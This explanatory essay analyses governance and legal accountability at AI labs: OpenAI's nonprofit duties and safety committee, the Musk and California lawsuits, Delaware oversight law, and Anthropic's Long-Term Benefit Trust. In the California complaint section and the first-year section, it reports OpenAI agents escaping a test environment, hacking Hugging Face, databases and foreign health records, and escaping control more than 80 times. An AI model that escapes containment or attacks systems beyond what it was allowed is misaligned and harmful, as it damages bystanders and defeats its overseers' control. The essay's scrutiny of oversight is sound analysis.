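Directors could also consider money in good faith. Taylor (2025), writing as chairman of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. A director could argue on that basis that an early release serves humanity because it pays for medical research. A strict reader would answer that the Foundation is a stockholder too, so its financial gains are among the interests that directors must ignore.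 But the director could reply that revenue keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, and the rule doesn't exclude that argument. A director who sincerely believes OpenAI should stay ahead could therefore make the same decision as one who only wants the share price to rise.

It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI has never said publicly what it counts as a safety or security decision, and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Prices, access for poor countries and the division of profits would usually fall outside the rule, so the directors could balance humanity's interests against others when deciding them.

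### The first year

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory." He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit."

Kolter supplied some in May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model "two times," that its requests for more information had held up others, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, since he gave it under oath and the company could have contradicted him. But OpenAI has not said which models were late, for how long, or how much the delays hurt the company, and one would need to know this to judge the committee's independence. The lack of pushback could mean that the company accepts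 the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is equipped for more than that. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified at the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the Foundation doesn't do research. Still, the agreements make the Foundation responsible for checking the company's safety work, which is difficult to do without technical staff.

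The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants over the attack, but relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

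Some of the coalition's other criticisms concern care more than loyalty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, calls for a review at least once a year. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated it for seventeen months, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI was also supposed to update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of capability, but it gave its Astra model that rating for hacking without doing so first. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training, and in August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

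The two boards still have mostly the same members. At first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, which OpenAI defends as a way to "avoid fragmented governance." David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its own board only. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, called the appointment the bare minimum. The Foundation appointed no more directors than it had to, but it could have chosen someone who knew much less about the risks.

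The same page lists business dealings for which Paul would need approval from Nora, a court or the beneficiaries. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Delaware company law generally protects such a deal if informed directors with no stake approve it in good faith. The agreements add only a requirement for "conflict of interest policies," and Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy.

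The table combines the coalition's ratings from September 2026 with later events. The coalition opposed the restructuring, and its rating "potentially noncompliant" expresses a suspicion rather than a court's finding.

| Commitment | Public record |
|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The provision is in the certificate; rated "potentially noncompliant" in practice |
| The committee can halt releases | Rated "compliant" after Kolter's testimony |
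| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Rated "potentially noncompliant"; the service agreement is not public |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Met by Christiano's appointment |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Only Altman is an employee, but rated "potentially noncompliant" because of other directors' business ties |
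| Independent directors run the audit, pay and nominating committees | No public confirmation of who sits on them |
| The company publishes a yearly mission report | No sign of one by early December 2026 |

The missing report is the only account that the agreements promise to the public. The memorandum sets no date for it, but a year had passed by late October 2026, so on the natural reading the report is overdue. The memorandum also sets few standards for the report's contents, so OpenAI could try to demonstrate "progress toward its mission" with success stories. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how the committee has used its powers, what it learned about safety incidents and when, and how directors who sit on two boards handle their two sets of duties. The attorneys general may already know some of this from their regular meetings with OpenAI, but those meetings are private.

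### Two masters

OpenAI's answer to most of these worries is that the Foundation and the company have identical missions. In Taylor's words, the structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together." But a duty of loyalty matters only when the two conflict, as when the safest course for humanity would cost investors a lot of money.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this problem about an earlier proposal by Jack Balkin. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe fiduciary duties to the users whose data they collect, as doctors and lawyers do to their patients and clients. Khan and Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that Facebook's directors already owed fiduciary duties to stockholders under Delaware law. Stockholders profit when users spend more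 time on the site and reveal more about themselves, but users are often better off doing less of both. A director who owed loyalty to both groups would therefore face a conflict at the center of the business. The duty to users would either yield to the duty to stockholders and mean little, or require a change in company law that Balkin had not worked out. Khan and Pozen also doubted that a legal duty could do much against a business model that rewarded the opposite behavior.

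Balkin responded that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, obeying it would not betray stockholders, any more than obeying pollution law does. This answers the legal objection well, but it depends on a legislature passing the statute.

Investors buy OpenAI's stock under a certificate of incorporation that excludes their returns from safety decisions, so a director who delays a dangerous model breaches no duty to them. This answers Khan and Pozen's legal objection, but only for safety decisions. In other decisions, the statute still requires directors to balance several interests.

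The rule does much less about incentives. Nine people must ignore investors' returns when they consider safety but weigh them when they consider other matters. The memorandum requires yearly training for directors with two seats, to ensure that they serve the mission and not "private or other interests," but the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it. Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, suggests that training will not be enough. She argues that AI systems cost so much to develop and run that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic must all keep raising money and so "move to the beat of the market." Three companies are a small sample, and they all compete for the same capital, so her comparison can't show how any of them would have behaved without its safeguards. The delays that Kolter described suggest that OpenAI's safeguards have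 made some difference. But the events of 2023 support her view that a board has trouble resisting the people who finance and staff the company.

If OpenAI went public, it would matter more which decisions the safety rule covers. Investors with $2 million of stock could sue if they thought the board had given their interests too little weight. Directors who had postponed a profitable model would then want to show that they had made a safety decision, while directors who had rushed one out would want to call it an ordinary product launch. The contract that defines the committee's right of approval might help to settle whether the rule applied, but OpenAI has not published it.

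## Two lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct

No court has decided whether OpenAI has kept its written duty to humanity. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and helped to fund it, asked a federal court to decide a similar question, but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, but he relied on laws that apply to businesses whether or not they have a duty to humanity.

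### Who can sue over a charity's conduct

Suppose Nora gives $50,000 to a charity that teaches families to read, and its directors spend the money on a boat for themselves. The families lose their lessons, but they can't sue, because none of them had a right to a lesson. In the United States, the state attorney general sues instead, as the public's representative.

Courts stop the public from suing charities partly because a charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations on lawyers. Plaintiffs might also make conflicting demands. If anyone in the world could sue OpenAI's nonprofit, one person might demand the early release of a model that helps doctors, and another might demand that nobody ever release it. The drawback of excluding the public is that one official decides whether anyone enforces the charity's duties at all. That official may have a small staff and thousands of charities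 to watch, and courts rarely review a decision not to sue.

A charity's directors can sometimes sue their fellow directors. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority, who wanted to stop teaching osteopathy and turn the college into an ordinary medical school. The court thought an attorney general might never learn of wrongdoing that fellow trustees could see. An OpenAI director who believed the nonprofit was abandoning its mission might have a similar claim, but would normally have to file it while still on the board. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 left the board within days.

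Donors have weaker rights than many of them expect. A Connecticut foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships, which the university awarded to nursing students. The university then closed its nursing school and, the foundation alleged, moved the money into its general funds. In 1997 the state's supreme court held that the foundation couldn't sue, because it had not reserved a right to enforce the terms of its gift. Some states now give donors stronger rights, and the *Uniform Trust Code* lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue. To rely on that rule, a donor has to show that the gift created a trust.

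Courts occasionally allow lawsuits by people with a special interest in a charity. In 1990 a court in Washington, D.C., let elderly widows challenge the closing of a home for poor widows because the group was small and easy to define. Humanity is neither small nor easy to define. An attorney general may also allow a private person to sue in the state's name, while keeping control of the case.

Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project, petitioned Bonta to revisit his 2025 agreement with OpenAI and to check whether the Foundation was independent enough. ArcaMax reports that the coalition also wrote to him about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, calling the insiders' stakes in the chipmaker "evidence of self-dealing" under a California statute on charities. Neither request obliged Bonta to act, and OpenAI could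 answer the second by saying that the contract belonged to its business and not to the charity.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. The two claims that mattered at the 2026 trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On the first, Musk argued that he had given the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, so OpenAI held it in trust for that purpose and broke the trust by using it to build a for-profit company. Unjust enrichment means gaining at another's expense in a way that makes it unfair to keep the gain.

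Musk sought remedies much like those a court could impose on Paul. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted Altman off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and hundreds of billions of dollars. The best-known figure, $134 billion, was about 3,500 times what he had donated because it was an estimate of what the defendants had gained. A disloyal fiduciary has to give up gains even when they are much larger than the loss.

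OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached, and that OpenAI had restructured because it needed money to compete with Google DeepMind. If they were right about the gifts, Musk had not created a charitable trust and was in Nora's position after an ordinary donation to the literacy charity, with no written condition to enforce. He had no trust deed and relied largely on emails and on what the founders had told each other. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she treated whether a trust existed as a close question.

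OpenAI could make this defense without denying that it had a charitable mission, because a charity can owe the public a duty that the attorney general enforces without owing anything to a particular donor. In a letter to Bonta two months after the judge's March 2025 ruling, OpenAI (2025) called that mission its "North Star."

Musk was also poorly placed to represent humanity, since he owned a rival company that would have gained if OpenAI had been forced to restructure again. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop him from doing further damage. His suit is a strong example for people who favor tight limits on donors' lawsuits. But Musk, like Meinhard, could afford to see his case through, and a donor with less money and no grudge would probably have given up long before a trial.

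Musk tried to bring in California Attorney General Bonta, who could have sued without proving that the gifts came with conditions. Musk named him in the lawsuit, but Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta's office also declined to join Musk's side. When Musk asked again, the office replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that it was answering only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

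On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted it and said that substantial evidence supported it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had enriched themselves unfairly.

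Such time limits generally run from when a plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the wrong. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft," almost four years before he sued in federal court. The limits are reasonable for a donor, who can watch what a charity does with his money. They would work badly for later generations, because someone born in 2040 can't complain about a decision made in 2026 until long after the usual period has ended. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so Bonta could still bring a claim about events in 2019, although his 2025 agreement makes that unlikely.

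Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but as of early December 2026 no news outlet appears to have reported that he had done so. An appeal would probably also be decided on the time limits. If he won, a court would still have to decide whether a trust had existed.

### California's complaint

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice says in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned what was happening from Hugging Face, days later. In a letter written with other states in August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) objected that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the test environment was isolated.

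Bonta filed his 31-page complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and the company on November 16 in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while testing them, but assured the public that it strictly controlled the tests. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI later told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents' other targets allegedly included databases of software code, public information websites and foreign governments' health records.

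In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix it. That effort included detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

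Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. The complaint's caption cites two statutes. One is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements to the public. The other concerns public nuisances, which interfere unreasonably with rights that many people share. A blocked road is the traditional example, but California courts have also applied the idea to lead paint in people's homes.

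The penalty under the unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe no more than $200,000. If the court counted one violation for each customer who had read a misleading promise, and there were 10 million such customers, the maximum would be $25 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the final sum.

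### Suing without the duty to humanity

Neither statute named in the complaint's caption requires the defendant to be a fiduciary. The introduction calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and says AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business." It does not invoke the nonprofit's charitable purpose or the agreement Bonta signed in 2025, although the complaint names the Foundation as a defendant. Charity law could still enter the case, because the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws.

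Bonta was better placed than almost anyone to sue OpenAI over its duty to humanity. He supervises the nonprofit and has a written agreement with it that includes the rule on safety decisions. But to show a breach of that rule, he would have to prove the directors' reasons, which is hard. For a deception claim, he can instead compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with what happened in them.

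The available remedies may also have influenced Bonta. If a court ordered disloyal directors to compensate the charity, the money would go to the OpenAI Foundation, one of the defendants, whereas civil penalties go to public treasuries. He may also have been reluctant to test his own agreement so soon. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized." If he accused OpenAI of breaking them, people would ask whether he had settled for too little.

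His choice is therefore weak evidence that a fiduciary claim would have failed. Attorneys general tend to use familiar statutes that carry penalties. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) over ChatGPT also relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, but Florida had no agreement with OpenAI to enforce. California had one, and its lawyers still found it more useful to treat OpenAI as an ordinary business. The same approach would work against a lab with no charitable mission, which matters if Pusateri is right that the whole industry has the problem.

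But ordinary business law has a gap too. MLex (2026) reported before the suit that some observers thought consumer protection statutes might not fit internal tests of products that nobody was selling. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, not a customer who had believed OpenAI's promises. The public nuisance claim may fill the gap, since it doesn't depend on a sale, but OpenAI will probably argue that a few dozen break-ins did not interfere with a public right. Bonta is suing for the people of California, so the foreign health records serve as evidence of the danger, and the governments that hold them stand to receive nothing. A duty of care owed to humanity would cover a dangerous test whether or not the model was for sale and wherever the victims lived.

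The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If Paul refused to produce his records, a judge would tend to resolve doubts about the missing money against him, because keeping records was his job. Under the two statutes, doubts are not resolved in Bonta's favor in this way, and he has to prove his case with documents he is still trying to obtain. He was already entitled to meet OpenAI's senior staff every quarter, but if the allegation is true, those meetings did not give him the information he needed.

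### Whether the directors took enough care

Paul is liable for ordinary carelessness. If a tenant tells him that the boiler smells of gas and he forgets to call anyone, he must pay for the damage to the building. OpenAI's directors face a much more forgiving test, because Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do this.

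The excuse does not cover bad faith, so stockholders who think a board ignored a danger usually sue under the Caremark standard. Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that gave its stockholders very little, because their case against the directors was so weak. He called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out the two ways of winning:

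1. The directors completely failed to set up any system for reporting serious risks to them.
2. They had a system but consciously failed to oversee it, for instance by ignoring warnings that reached them.

Either way, the plaintiff must prove that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware courts therefore treat this as a breach of loyalty, even though most people would call it a failure of care.

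A few cases have survived a motion to dismiss. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, a stockholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019, reasoning that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Stockholders of the software company SolarWinds sued after hackers used its product to reach its customers, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. A judge dismissed that case in 2022, because two committees were responsible for the subject and poor reporting by a committee was not bad faith.

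OpenAI looks more like SolarWinds on the first test. It has a Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter testified had twice asked for a model to be delayed. A stockholder could reply that these were decisions about releases, and that nobody was telling the board about escapes during testing. That would be a serious failing, but it is not the same as having no system.

The second test depends on who saw the warnings. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI "disregarded red flags." Delaware lawyers also use "red flags" to mean warnings that should have alarmed a board. But Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI ignored *or missed* the signs. If engineers missed them, the directors had nothing to disregard, and if engineers noticed them but told nobody, OpenAI's reporting was poor, as SolarWinds's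 was. The directors would face a serious risk of liability only if a warning reached them and they knowingly let the tests continue, and no public evidence shows that one reached them.

OpenAI's position is worse than SolarWinds's in one respect, because its own agents were the attackers. The judge in the SolarWinds case stressed that the company had been the victim of a crime and had not broken the law itself. Delaware courts are much readier to blame a board that lets its company break the law, so a stockholder's case becomes stronger if Bonta proves that the testing was unlawful. The directors also can't plead ignorance about any future escape, now that they have heard of more than 80 escapes. They could still point to the new safeguards, and a sincere response usually defeats an accusation of bad faith even if it proves inadequate.

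Delaware is lenient with directors for a reason that does not apply to humanity. Stockholders usually want directors to take risks, because they share in the profits if the risks succeed and can spread their money across many companies in case they fail. Directors who feared ruin over every mistake would take too few risks for them. A hospital whose records an escaped agent had copied would have no share in OpenAI's profits and could not spread its risk by selling stock.

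The hospital could not bring a Caremark claim in any case. A stockholder brings such a claim on the company's behalf, so any damages the directors had to pay for endangering the public would go to OpenAI.

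## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to make its directors answer to people who don't profit from the company. In 2023 it gave the trustees of a new Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose some of its directors and, in time, most of them. The company now also has public investors. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

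### A trust that owns one share

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a single share, called Class T, which they use to elect and remove directors. They can't sell the share, and it never pays them anything. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no named beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as the company's, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

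That wording suggests the trustees owe their loyalty to humanity's benefit alone. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees must ensure that the company "responsibly balances" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation's directors to strike the same balance. A trustee who gave investors' returns no weight would arguably breach their duty. OpenAI's charter does put humanity first, whatever its legal force.

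Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining in 2026, it said the trust had appointed him. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, one seat was empty in late October, and the other three trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

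The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A strict rule would also cover donations to the nonprofits where some trustees work, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so the pledges total more than $110 billion.

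The duty of care is different. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed Anthropic closely for years, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Bernanke doesn't need to understand how to train a model to recognize a good director. But if the trustees had to judge whether their directors were accepting too much risk, they would need expert help, much as Paul would need a surveyor.

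### Who can sue the trustees

The trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. The required amount was still unclear in early October 2026, when loops, a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement was not public.

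The people who can enforce the trust have more reason to complain that the trustees care too much about humanity than that they care too little. If the trustees became lazy and kept electing directors who rushed out dangerous models, the company could sue them, but its managers would be enjoying the lax oversight. Long-standing investors could sue too, but they would probably be making money. If the trustees instead pushed Anthropic to give up profits for safety, the managers and investors would both have a motive to go to court.

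An investor who bought the stock because of the mission and holds a large enough stake might be an exception. Members of the public have no such right. A state attorney general could step in if the trust were a charity, but normally has no role in enforcing a private purpose trust.

### Seven seats on the board

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Its prospectus, first filed on October 26 and last amended on November 17, separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

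| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the other directors | No |
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
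| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The prospectus says that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the directors, but in practice that majority depends on one seat out of seven. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust elects three directors by itself. Class F and Class A shareholders elect three others, and the founders' 50.1 percent is enough to decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

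Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, hold two of the three seats that the founders fill. A September draft of the prospectus left the third open, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The trust's directors in early October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

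Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider reckless. They can't forbid the release, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they can replace three directors with people who would vote against it. If the founders' three directors vote for it, the seventh director decides, and the trustees can't replace that director without the committee. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. Under the rules in force before the offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

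The founders can't choose the seventh director alone either, because the trust makes the nomination. This arrangement probably favors someone both sides can accept, which may be sensible for ordinary business. But in a serious dispute over safety, the trust has three dependable votes, one short of a majority.

Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company." Anthropic counts as one because the trust has so much power over its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This exemption allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's seventh director.

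The founders have a much larger conflict of interest than the trustees. The founders' Class F share pays nothing, but each founder would still own about $4 billion of Class A stock after giving away 80 percent of their stock. Delaying a profitable model could cost a founder a great deal of money but would cost Bernanke nothing.

### How to overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and created it with "failsafe" provisions as a way to correct mistakes. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities rise as the trust gains the right to elect more directors.

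Critics thought investors could escape the trust when it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's power was hard to assess partly because outsiders couldn't find the rules. loops reported that the company's certificate of incorporation let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

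Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which they hold on top of their regular shares. Because a hedge fund can't buy Class E stock, this gives the trust better protection from outside investors, but not from people inside the company. Employees may know more than anyone about whether a model is dangerous, but they also have much of their wealth in the company. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board that had dismissed him.

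The founders' control lasts only while enough of them remain. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, and if they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. Founders who quit, die or sell too much stock can lose their place in the group. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, the share disappears. The trust's share has no such limit, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

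The remaining directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, a common defense against hostile takeovers. Anthropic says that if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. However, those provisions only require directors to balance public benefit against profit, and the new holder could choose directors willing to favor profit.

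### The objection that the guardians appointed themselves

In May 2026 Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and his co-author Idan Reiter criticized what they called "self-appointed mission guardians." They drew a comparison with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement left an independent board in charge of its social mission, and the independent members chose their own successors.

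In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds, according to Fortune (2026). Fried told the magazine that the independent directors "could do whatever they wanted," however badly it hurt Unilever, and were difficult to remove. He called the arrangement "ill-considered" and had assumed nobody would copy it.

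The comparison fits Anthropic's trust in one important way. Other trustees had chosen three of the four trustees serving in October 2026, and nobody had elected any of the four on behalf of the public. A body that picks its own members can drift for years with no outsider able to correct it. If its members came to admire the company's managers, they would probably choose successors who did too.

Ben & Jerry's is weaker evidence that such guardians are too powerful. Unilever was worth more than $100 billion, and when a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them and no money leaves the company. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The independent board sued, failed to get an injunction and settled. The board caused Unilever a lot of trouble but could not make it carry out the decision.

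Fried's objection is also mainly about harm to investors, and Anthropic's investors knew what they were buying. The prospectus disclosed that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes and that the company might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. They still paid more than Anthropic's estimated range. A stockholder who dislikes the trustees can sell, as a Unilever stockholder could, but somebody who fears Anthropic's models has no similar way to escape the risk.

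Self-appointment is a problem for humanity because nobody can dismiss a guardian who neglects humanity's interests. The failsafe doesn't solve this, because it gives the power to stockholders or insiders, who have their own reasons to want a weaker trust. Fried worries that people with a stake in the company can't easily remove self-appointed guardians, while the earlier critics worried that they could. To satisfy both, Anthropic would have to find someone to supervise the trustees who doesn't profit from the company and wasn't appointed by the trustees.

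### Anthropic's case against investor control

Anthropic based its argument for the trust on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to a transaction. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can refuse to pay them and an employee can ask for a raise, but someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model had no chance to bargain. Yet only stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors of an ordinary company, and directors often receive stock as pay. Anthropic concluded that the usual rules would lead its board to favor investors in the decisions that mattered most to everyone else.

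Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme cases, for instance by making sure that its leaders had reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to interfere in daily business, where it thought safety and profit usually went together.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of what can happen without such protection. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the site, Gadinis said, Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. A public benefit corporation's directors could at least have weighed the effect on the public.

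This is a good argument for limiting investors' control, and a sale to a reckless buyer could do more harm at an AI company than at Twitter. But it does little to support the choice of these particular trustees. Outsiders with no stake in Anthropic have no financial reason to favor investors, but they also have none to spend their free time reading safety reports. Protecting his reputation may be enough to motivate Bernanke if people can see what he does as a trustee, but most of the trust's work is private.

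Investors still have some influence. A Class A shareholder's vote may never matter, but now that the shares are listed, an investor with about 24,100 of them, worth $2 million at the offering price, can sue over how the directors balance interests.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most serious test of loyalty so far came in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 when the company was worth about $4 billion, required stronger safeguards for more powerful models. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original policy as saying that, if safeguards fell behind, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training." According to the same newsletter, a longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast," as Ulysses had his crew tie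 him up before they sailed past the sirens. But Anthropic could release itself from its commitments, whereas Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied.

Anthropic argued in the revised policy that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals.

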